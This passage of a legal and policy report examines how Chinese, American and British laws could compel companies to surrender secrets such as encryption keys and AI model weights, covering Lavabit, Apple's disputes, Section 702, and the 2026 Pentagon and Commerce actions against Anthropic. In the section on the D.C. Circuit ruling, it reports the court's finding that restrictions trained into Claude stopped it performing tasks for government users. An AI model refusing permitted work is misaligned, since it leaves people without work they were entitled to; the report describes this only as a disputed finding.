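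Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the reports in *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found that the ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency centre, whose partners include a body belonging to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. They did not show that hackers used any particular report. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* said that Chinese groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but better-funded hackers or better detection could also explain the increase.

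The duty to report software flaws extends Beijing's reach to weights held by developers with no office, staff or customers in China. If a developer's storage system runs on software from a supplier under this duty, Chinese agencies might learn of a way to break in before the developer can install a fix. A supplier can accept a duty to report flaws more easily than an order to sabotage its own products.

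### Whose copy of the weights the law could reach

The first four rows of this table apply Mannheimer Swartling's analysis to weights. The last two extend the same reasoning to investors and data centres.

| Person or company | Position under the law | What officials could seek |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | Covered | Any weights it has not published |
| Chinese office of a foreign developer | Covered, but the foreign parent is not | Copies the office holds or can fetch |
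| Foreign subsidiary of a Chinese group, such as a cloud operator | Possibly covered, and its parent can instruct it | Customers' weights on its machines |
| Chinese citizen working abroad | Possibly covered, though local law may forbid compliance | Whatever that person's account can copy |
| Chinese minority investor | The investor is covered, the developer is not | What the investor learns as a shareholder |
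| Foreign cloud operator's Chinese company | Covered | Copies on its servers in China |

A developer can address the risks in most of these rows. For example, it can keep weights out of its Chinese office and avoid renting servers from a cloud operator with a Chinese parent company. A minority investor usually cannot order anyone to copy the weights. The fourth row is harder to address. A ban on hiring Chinese citizens would be crude, because it would exclude many people whom no agency will approach and miss naturalised engineers whose parents still live in China. Limiting what any single employee can copy works regardless of citizenship.

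In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, changed its terms to exclude organisations controlled by companies from unsupported countries, including any that such companies own by more than half, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic already refused to serve China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic explained that the law in places like China can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies find this hard to resist wherever they are and whatever their staff would prefer. This is close to Mannheimer Swartling's view of foreign subsidiaries and contradicts Zhong Lun's.

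That decision did not affect access to model weights, because customers use Claude over the internet and never receive the weights. Anthropic was concerned about what customers could do with Claude's answers, including training rival models on them. The ownership test would be more useful if a developer applied it to companies that store or run its weights. A cloud operator compelled to cooperate may be able to hand over the model itself, while a customer has only its own data and the model's replies.

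## Secret orders in the United States: Lavabit, Apple and Section 702

American officials can also demand a company's secrets and forbid it to mention the demand. Companies that receive these demands can fight them in court, unlike companies in China, and judges sometimes unseal the court records years later. One of the fullest records concerns Lavabit, a small email company in Dallas that tried in 2013 to keep the FBI from getting the encryption keys that protected all its customers.

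### Lavabit and the keys that protected every user

Ladar Levison, Lavabit's owner, sold encrypted email to about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who gave journalists classified documents about American surveillance. Lavabit encrypted customers' stored messages so that, in theory, only the customer could read them. A second layer of encryption, SSL, protected data travelling between customers and Lavabit's servers, using private keys that the company held. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *In re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), Lavabit had only five key pairs, one for each mail protocol. Anyone who obtained a private key could read customers' traffic or impersonate the server.

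The first demands covered only Snowden's account. On 10 June 2013, according to papers later unsealed from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, a magistrate judge ordered Lavabit to disclose the account's records, such as billing details and login times, but not message contents. Lavabit could tell nobody except its lawyer. On 28 June the court let the FBI install a pen register, a device that records who contacts whom and when, and run it for 60 days. This order required Lavabit to provide all the "information, facilities, and technical assistance" needed to install it.

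FBI agents went to Levison's home the same day. He told them that he was technically able to decrypt the data but would not, because that would defeat his own system. Within hours the court ordered him to supply the data unencrypted or face criminal contempt. In July Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60 days, or to deliver it daily for another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and had no way to check what he supplied.

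On 16 July the government obtained a warrant for the encryption keys. Levison let the FBI install its device, but without the keys the agents couldn't tell which part of the encrypted traffic belonged to their target. On 1 August Judge Claude Hilton ordered Levison to hand over the keys. He accepted that the government would not collect other customers' data, although the keys would make this possible. Levison responded with an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type, most of it illegible. Hilton then fined him and the company $5,000 a day from 6 August. Levison gave up the keys on 7 August, after at most $10,000 in fines, and shut Lavabit down.

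Lavabit protected all its customers with the same key, so an order about one customer required it to hand over the key that protected everyone. A company with separate keys for each customer could have surrendered one without exposing the rest. A cloud operator has the same problem as Lavabit if it encrypts a developer's weights and other customers' files with a shared key.

The ban on disclosure kept the keys useful. Lavabit's opening brief (2013) complained that the company could not warn its customers or the authority that vouched for its keys, and noted that this authority promptly revoked them once the case became public. Closing the company also left no new traffic to read. Neither revoking keys nor closing would help a developer that had handed over its weights, because it could not recall the copy.

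Lavabit lost its appeal in April 2014 on procedural grounds. At his first hearing, where he had no lawyer, Levison had objected in a single sentence that surrendering the keys would compromise his whole network. The appeals court found this too vague to preserve his later argument that the law on pen registers did not cover encryption keys. It also declined to review the warrant, because the pen register order alone could support the fines. The case shows that a court can obtain a master key in practice, but it does not settle whether the law allows this.

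Levison could not name the target until June 2016, when Hilton lifted the gag order after three years and five attempts, according to Lavabit (2016). By then a redaction error in the court file had already revealed that the target was Snowden.

### Apple and the software that did not exist

Levison already had the keys the FBI wanted, but in 2016 the FBI asked Apple for something the company would have had to create. The FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses and enforced growing delays between guesses. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI get past these protections, most likely by writing a special version of the phone's software. Apple would have to sign this software with its private key, because an iPhone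 accepts only system software that Apple has signed.

Pym relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help install a pen register, but warned that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It argued that no court could force a company to write code that undermined its customers' security, and that other governments would demand the same tool. The government answered that it wanted help with one phone, which Apple could keep on its premises.

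The government also suggested, in a footnote to its brief of 10 March, that if Apple did not want to write the software, the FBI could do so with Apple's source code and signing key, citing the Lavabit decision. This weakens the distinction between making a company hand over what it has and making it build what it lacks, because a company that refuses to build a tool may still hold the key that lets someone else build it.

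No court ruled on Apple's objections. The day before the hearing in March, the government announced that an outside party had offered a way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help, and Pym withdrew the order.

In a separate drug case, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, James Orenstein, had refused to order Apple to unlock an older iPhone. Apple already had the means to extract data from that model, so Orenstein's refusal did not depend on the burden of inventing something new. The government dropped its appeal after someone supplied the passcode. The two cases leave it uncertain how far the All Writs Act reaches in either situation, though an order to build will usually be easier to resist because the company can point to work it would have to do. (The United Kingdom's later secret order to Apple also sought access that the company had designed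 its system not to have.)

For weights, the distinction favours the government because the file already exists. Apple's objection about engineering work would matter more if a developer had built its systems so that nobody could export the weights, because its engineers would first have to remove that protection. It would also matter if officials wanted a new version of the model without its safeguards, though someone else with the weights could do that retraining.

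### National security letters

The FBI can demand some records without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter, in which a senior FBI official certifies that the records are relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. Telephone and internet companies must supply a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records. Under other statutes, banks and credit agencies must provide financial information. The letters do not authorise the FBI to demand the contents of messages or files.

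Most national security letters come with a non-disclosure order. Recipients can challenge the letter or the order, and since 2015 the FBI must go to court to justify the order if a recipient asks it to. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not discuss its full contents until 2015.

The FBI could not use a national security letter to obtain a copy of a model. It might still use one to find out who was behind an account with access to a model, or which employees had debts. It would then need another power, or an employee's cooperation, to obtain the model itself.

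### Section 702 and the definition of a provider

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives agencies much wider access than a letter does. They use it to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American companies, without a warrant for each person. Congress added it in 2008 to replace the temporary law behind Yahoo's secret court fight that year. According to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), agencies target hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, the same risk Yahoo faced.

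Every year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the certifications and the rules for choosing targets and handling data, but does not approve individual targets. Officials then send directives to companies, which must provide all the "information, facilities, or assistance" necessary for the collection and keep the collection secret. The government read similar wording as covering Lavabit's keys. A company can challenge a directive before the court, which normally has 30 days to decide.

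The law originally covered telephone companies, email and cloud services, and other communication services with access to people's messages. In 2022 the court ruled that one company, whose name remains secret, fell outside this definition, and an appeals panel agreed in 2023. The *New York Times* reported that the company was a data centre for cloud computing. Congress responded in April 2024 by adding any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, but it exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

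Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, warned that the new wording could let the government force almost anyone who maintains a server or a cable to help it. The Justice Department promised to apply the wording only to the type of company involved in the court case. A later administration could drop that promise without asking Congress.

On its face, the 2024 definition covers the operator of a building where a developer rents space for its own servers, if those servers carry or store communications. The operator often has no password for the machines, but it controls the doors, the cables and the power. It could let agents copy an encrypted disk or attach a device to a cable. To read the weights, the agents would still need a key or access to the weights while they were in use and unencrypted.

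### What Congress did in 2026

The 2024 law ran for only two years. In April 2026 Congress passed two short extensions, the second lasting until 12 June. Between the extensions, the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until April 2029, attached to an unrelated Senate bill. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the bill would have required a monthly review of every FBI search for an American's information and set criminal penalties for knowing violations of the search rules. It would also have barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up.

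The argument was mainly about the messages that the agencies collect when Americans are in touch with a foreign target. Critics in both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for those messages, and officials said this would be unnecessary and slow. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support an extension while he had the job, which ended the negotiations. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the authority lapsed the next day.

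Collection continued after the law lapsed. The surveillance court had approved another year of it on 17 March, and the law lets an approved certification run its course, so companies still had to comply until March 2027. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reported that, before the lapse, Senator Chuck Grassley had warned of litigation and a possible interruption. In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that collection had not fallen substantially, but that companies might start to refuse if Congress did not renew the law.

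By mid-November 2026 Congress had still not renewed Section 702. Some senators wanted to attach the renewal to a must-pass bill, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they were considering the annual defence bill. Reform groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on warrants.

Even the ruling that allowed the programme to continue was secret. The government had to publish it, or a summary of its legal conclusions, by 13 September, but had not done so by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. News reports said that the court had found serious faults in how the FBI searched Americans' messages. A cloud customer who wanted to know what the court allowed would have had to rely on those reports.

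### Data that American companies store abroad

Moving a file to another country may not protect it from American legal demands. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant did not apply there. It won on appeal in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

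Under the CLOUD Act, the government still needs a warrant or other legal process. A provider can ask a judge to cancel or change an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance could break the law of a country that has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as the United Kingdom and Australia have. For other countries, a provider must rely on older, less certain rules about conflicts between laws. The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' files, so a customer who keeps the only key has some protection.

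The CLOUD Act applies to communication and cloud companies holding other people's data, but American courts have long used a similar test of control for a company's own documents. In 1983 an appeals court upheld a fine of $50,000 a day against Marc Rich, a Swiss commodity trading company, for withholding documents from an American grand jury. Swiss authorities then seized some of the documents to stop them from leaving the country. A developer that stores weights in a second country could face the same conflict, since its home state can order it to retrieve the file while the host state controls the building where it is stored.

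### Which of these powers could reach weights

No publicly known order under any of the powers in this table has demanded the weights of an AI model. Lavabit's case was about encryption keys, and Apple's was about data on a phone.

| Power | Who can receive the order | Possible route to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | Anyone holding the file, including a cloud operator | Direct, if the weights are relevant to a crime |
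| Pen register order | A communications provider | Indirect, through keys, if courts accept the government's reading |
| All Writs Act order | A company closely connected to a case | Help in carrying out a warrant, such as unlocking storage |
| National security letter | Communications and financial companies | None, though it can identify account holders |
| Section 702 directive | Providers, including some data-centre operators | Files of a foreign developer on American-run machines |
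| CLOUD Act | Cloud and communication companies under US jurisdiction | Extends a warrant to copies stored abroad |

A warrant would be the most straightforward way to obtain an American developer's weights, but the government would have to connect them with a crime. Lavabit argued that its keys were neither evidence of a crime nor a tool used to commit one, and the appeals court did not rule on that argument. A developer could make the same argument about its weights in most investigations of its customers. The argument would be harder to make if prosecutors alleged that the model itself was stolen or had carried out a crime.

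Section 702 is poorly suited to obtaining an American developer's weights, because the law forbids targeting Americans, and a company incorporated in the United States normally counts as one. A French or Japanese developer that keeps its weights with an American cloud operator has less protection, because its staff are foreigners abroad and the files they upload might count as stored communications. The model would still need to fall under one of the kinds of intelligence that officials had certified to the court, which is conceivable if it has military uses.

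All these powers depend on a connection to an investigation, an intelligence purpose or a communications service. A government that wanted a model for its own use would probably look to laws on industry and trade, such as the Defense Production Act and export-control letters, which became an issue for Anthropic in 2026. Because of secrecy, as in China, the absence of a known demand for weights is weak evidence that none has been made. Levison waited three years to speak freely and Merrill eleven, and the AI models that would most interest a government are only a few years old.

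## The United Kingdom's secret order to Apple

The San Bernardino case never settled whether an American court can make a company build a way into its own product. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers secretly order companies to do this. The Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing and domestic security, used the Act against Apple over encrypted backups, and the two sides were still in court in November 2026. The dispute is about customers' data, not AI model weights.

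### How a technical capability notice works

Section 253 of the Act lets the Home Secretary give a "relevant operator" a technical capability notice. Relevant operators are postal and telecommunications companies, and the Act defines telecommunications broadly enough to include internet services such as cloud storage. Before giving a notice, she must consult the company, consider the cost, technical feasibility and number of users affected, and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve her decision. A company that objects can ask her to review the notice, and she must then consult a technical advisory board and a commissioner.

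A notice can require a company to maintain equipment or services for the authorities, and to be able to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The notice alone doesn't give the authorities access to anyone's data. If a cloud company stores files that only its customers can decrypt, for example, a notice could make it keep a key of its own. Once the police obtained a warrant against a particular suspect, the company would use the key to hand over that person's files in readable form.

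The Act lets the Home Secretary give a notice to a company outside the United Kingdom and require it to act abroad. She can enforce a notice by asking a court for an injunction, and a company that defies the injunction risks punishment for contempt of court. Neither the recipient nor its employees may reveal the existence or contents of a notice without her permission.

### The January 2025 notice

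The notice to Apple concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of its iCloud storage service. As The Record explains, the feature creates and keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read the files even when it receives a lawful demand. Customers who don't turn it on get standard protection, under which Apple holds the keys to most of their iCloud data.

The *Washington Post* revealed the notice on 7 February 2025. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) summarises the article, which said that the Home Secretary had served the notice in January and wanted a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* later reported, citing court documents, that Apple had to provide access under a warrant and remove its encryption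 where this was "reasonably practicable".

Later that month, Apple stopped offering the feature to new customers in the UK and told existing users that they would have to turn it off themselves to keep using their accounts. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, the change affected device backups, photos, notes and several other kinds of data. iMessages, FaceTime calls, stored passwords and health data remained end-to-end encrypted. Customers in every other country could still use the feature.

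Apple said that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. But withdrawing the feature gave the British government much of what it wanted at home, because Apple again held keys to British customers' backups and could answer warrants for them. The *Washington Post* had predicted that Apple would withdraw the feature and that doing so would not satisfy the demand for access in other countries.

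### The attempt to keep the case secret

Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Secretary asked the judges to hide the existence of the claim, its subject and the names of the parties, and to leave the hearing of 14 March 2025 off the public list. The judges refused because a hearing that the public did not know about would be "a truly extraordinary step" and she had not shown that an anonymous listing would do any harm.

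On 7 April the judges also refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret. They accepted that they had to follow the Home Secretary's view of national security unless it was irrational or legally flawed, but ruled against her for reasons they gave only in a private judgment. The ruling made public that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over technical capability notices. Neither side had confirmed that Apple had received one, and the judges took no position on whether the press reports were true.

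Five members of the US Congress had written to ask that Apple be free to discuss the matter with them. The tribunal replied that it had no power to allow this and that they could ask the Home Secretary, so they needed a British minister's permission to hear from Apple about a threat to their constituents' data.

### American pressure and the narrower notice

The American government publicly objected long before any court considered whether the notice was lawful. On 25 February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said that a foreign order for a backdoor would clearly violate Americans' privacy and create a weakness that hostile hackers could exploit. President Trump said the British demand was like something one would hear about in China. In July the *Financial Times* quoted a British official who thought the Home Office would have to back down because the matter had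 annoyed the American vice-president. On 19 August Gabbard announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor to Americans' data.

Ten days later, Computer Weekly reported on a court filing that described the notice as covering iCloud customers worldwide. The notice required Apple to keep the ability to disclose several categories of backup data, which could include encryption keys, photographs and records identifying a person or device. It did not allow bulk interception. The filing is good evidence of the worldwide scope, but it is not an official admission because the tribunal had decided to hear the case on "assumed facts". This method lets judges discuss a secret order in public without confirming it.

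The *Financial Times* reported on 1 October 2025 that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, this time covering only British users. The newspaper's British sources said Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. British users had no foreign government to protect them as Washington had protected American users.

On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, told Computer Weekly that Apple might have decided it was unlikely to win against an order limited to British users. If that was Apple's view, it changed within a year.

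### Apple's second challenge

Apple filed a new claim in July 2026. The public learned of it in early August, after the tribunal notified Liberty and Privacy International, two campaign groups that had been challenging the whole system of notices since March 2025. The tribunal had planned to hear their case in December 2026, but Apple's new claim made that date impractical.

Before any trial, the judges had to decide whether the parties could say in public that the notice existed. The Home Office had some reason to expect them to say no, because in February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, had let it refuse to confirm or deny whether it held information about the notice, according to the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

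The tribunal ruled against the Home Secretary on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that she had given Apple a technical capability notice. Her evidence was that ministers and officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny the notice's existence, and that investigations into the press reports had found no government source. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), she gave the judges no details of those investigations and no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had caused any damage.

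The judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers. The government had also allowed Apple to brief the US attorney general, the vice-president and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss details with Congress, as two American legislators told the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) in a letter. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted anyone could find the answer by asking Google's chatbot. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) calls the ruling the first in which a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

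The ruling did not cancel the notice or reveal its terms, and British customers still could not use Advanced Data Protection. Both sides expected a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists Apple's five arguments:

- The government may not order the interception of communications outside the United Kingdom.
- The Act does not let it dictate which security features a company offers.
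- It did not consult Apple properly before issuing the notice.
- The notice interferes disproportionately with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.
- The government has treated Apple less favourably than other technology companies.

According to Stanciuc, the tribunal can hear the first two entirely in public. According to Digitec, it can also hear the third that way. It will hear some of the rest in private sessions, which exclude the campaigners, or in closed sessions, which also exclude Apple. In a closed session, a barrister appointed by the tribunal presents the arguments that the absent parties might have made.

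### The arguments for and against the power

The government says it needs access to individuals' encrypted data, under warrant, to protect national security and fight crime. Formosa Deportiva's *Apple launches legal challenge against UK government demand to access data* mentions terrorism and child sexual abuse among these crimes, and reports the Home Office's view that the Act has robust safeguards and that the department uses these orders only when absolutely necessary. After the November ruling, a spokesperson told reporters that Apple had lawfully helped police and intelligence agencies for several years, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. Even if a judge approves a search of a suspect's backup, Apple cannot decrypt it without a key.

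Opponents reply that criminals and foreign spies could also use any access built for the police. Jurgita Miseviciute of the email company Proton told TechRadar that no backdoor can be limited to "the good guys" (*'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*). Apple makes a similar point about data breaches. The argument is sound up to a point, but Apple already accepts this risk for every customer who uses its standard protection, and the notice would have put customers who had chosen something stronger in the same position. Some of them, such as journalists with confidential sources, probably chose the stronger protection because a breach would hurt them badly.

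The worldwide scope of the January notice is harder to defend. Investigators may have wanted it because a suspect in London could have an account registered abroad, but it meant weaker protection for people in countries where British voters and judges have no say. If every government with a similar law did the same, customers everywhere would have only as much protection as the most demanding government allowed.

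Secrecy also weakens the government's case. The Home Office asked the public to trust its safeguards while trying to keep its use of the power secret. After two rulings against the Home Secretary on what the public could know, it is reasonable to doubt that all the secrecy was necessary, though parts of the notice may well contain details that would help criminals.

### What a similar notice could demand of an AI developer

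No public record shows that an AI developer has received a technical capability notice, so what one could demand can only be inferred from the Act and from Apple's experience. It is also unclear whether a developer would count as a relevant operator. A company whose chatbot stores and shares messages for people in Britain looks much like a cloud service, but one that only runs a research laboratory in London, with no public service there, would have a stronger argument that the Act does not apply to it.

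The closest equivalent to Apple's case would concern users' conversations, not the model's weights. If a developer planned to encrypt users' chats so that its own staff could not read them, a notice could require it to keep a way to disclose them under a warrant.

A notice has to support some other power, and several of those powers concern messages or records about messages, so they would not cover model weights. The Act also provides for equipment interference warrants, which let the authorities hack or search devices for any information stored on them. An official who wanted weights could obtain such a warrant on grounds of national security or serious crime, and use a notice to make sure that the company storing the weights could help. A government that only wanted a good model for its own departments would struggle to justify a warrant, though it might argue that national security required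 the model.

The most likely recipient would then be the data centre's operator. If a cloud company in London encrypted a developer's disks with its own keys, a notice could require it to be able to remove that encryption. The notice could not require the company to remove encryption the developer had applied before uploading the file, because the Act covers only protection applied by the operator or on its behalf. The authorities would have to go to the developer for the key.

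If a developer wanted to move its weights to hardware from which nobody could export them, officials might also use a notice to make it keep an export route open, much as they wanted Apple to keep access to backups. Amendments passed in 2024 strengthen the government's position by letting the Home Secretary require some companies to tell her in advance about changes that would reduce lawful access. They also stop a company from reducing existing access while she reviews a notice.

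Apple could respond by removing a feature in one country because it sets up customers' accounts country by country. An AI developer often uses the same weights in every market, so a way of extracting them built for the British government would put the model at risk everywhere. The developer could move its British copies abroad and serve British customers from there, though responses would be slower and it would have less computing capacity. The notice could still legally apply, but the police could not reach the weights by entering a British data centre, and the Home Secretary would have to rely on whatever staff, property or income the developer kept in the country.

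The secrecy rule would complicate any such decision, because if the notice went to a developer's British subsidiary, staff in London might need the Home Secretary's permission to tell headquarters in California. An American developer that found out might get the kind of help the US government gave Apple, and that government would probably care more about a leading model than about users' photographs. A British developer would have no foreign government to object on its behalf.

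## The US government's orders and threats to Anthropic in 2026

The US government helped Apple resist the British notice, but an American company has no such help when the pressure comes from the US government. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its Claude models on military terms, then blacklisted the company. In June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from accessing two of Anthropic's newest models. There is no public evidence that anyone obtained a copy of Claude's weights through either episode. The disputes were about who could use the models, on what terms, and which Anthropic employees could work on them.

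### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, show how the relationship broke down. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic's usage policy allowed military customers some uses it forbade to others, such as offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself.

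In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, its contractors and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

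The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military contractors from renting servers to the company. A government can therefore threaten a developer's access to the servers that hold its weights without sending the developer an order.

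The two limits on military use existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon or a main contractor had the model, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon already had a working model, so it wanted Anthropic's consent to wider use. Whoever ran the machines may have been able to get the weights, depending on who held the encryption keys, but Anthropic had supplied that model voluntarily.

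### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Act dates from the Korean War and, when Hegseth made his threat, was due to expire in September 2026. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, written that week, law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the Act's reach depended on exactly what the government demanded.

The main powers are in Title I. The president can require a company to put defence orders ahead of its other work, and the government does this routinely. He can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but courts have hardly tested it. A company that disobeys an order risks criminal penalties.

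If the Pentagon had ordered Claude without the contractual limits, it could have argued that this was the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could have replied that this was a new product, because it sold an unrestricted Claude to nobody. The regulations let companies reject orders for things they don't supply, and orders from buyers who won't meet their usual terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought that neither argument was certain to win, but that the broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government.

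An order to retrain Claude to remove the safety restrictions in the model itself would look much more like a demand for a new product. The FBI's requests to Apple raised a similar problem, although the government would start from a stronger position here because the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. But courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate its First Amendment right to free speech by making it express values it rejects, though the law on this is unsettled.

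Rozenshtein did not discuss an order for a copy of the weights, but under his distinction the weights would be an existing product, which favours the government. A developer that only sells access over the internet could argue that it has never supplied weights to a customer. That argument would be harder for Anthropic, which already provided models that ran on other organisations' systems.

The Act's earlier use on AI was much milder. President Biden used a different part, Title VII, to make developers report on their training, safety tests and weights, but he did not ask them to hand over the weights. Trump later withdrew Biden's order.

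No public record shows that the government carried out its threat under the Act. Rozenshtein pointed out that it might not have needed to, because even an uncertain power can change a company's behaviour. Anthropic did not change its behaviour, however, and the government turned to the supply-chain designation.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two separate statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

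The California case concerned a 2010 law against the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The court issued a preliminary injunction in March and gave final judgment, mostly for Anthropic, on 27 August. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, several days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. It relied on the fear that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim and argued only that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

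The court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech, that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation broke the 2010 law. It found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

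The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. On free speech, the court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

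The two courts disagreed less about the law than the results suggest. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that the 2010 law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. It read the 2018 law as covering an unreliable product whatever its maker intended, though the dissenting judge thought that law also required malice. The courts gave the same incidents different weight. The judge in California noted that refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial Claude, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the overseas operation.

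On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). It was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors that build Claude into federal work face legal risk and disruption unless and until Anthropic wins its case.

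If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon may treat safety restrictions trained into a model as a security risk even when the developer means no harm. A developer that wants defence work would then have a reason to train its models differently. The government could thus influence what goes into the weights without ordering anyone to change them.

### The letter of 12 June

In June, Anthropic's newest models were Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, a version with stronger cybersecurity abilities for selected users. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026).

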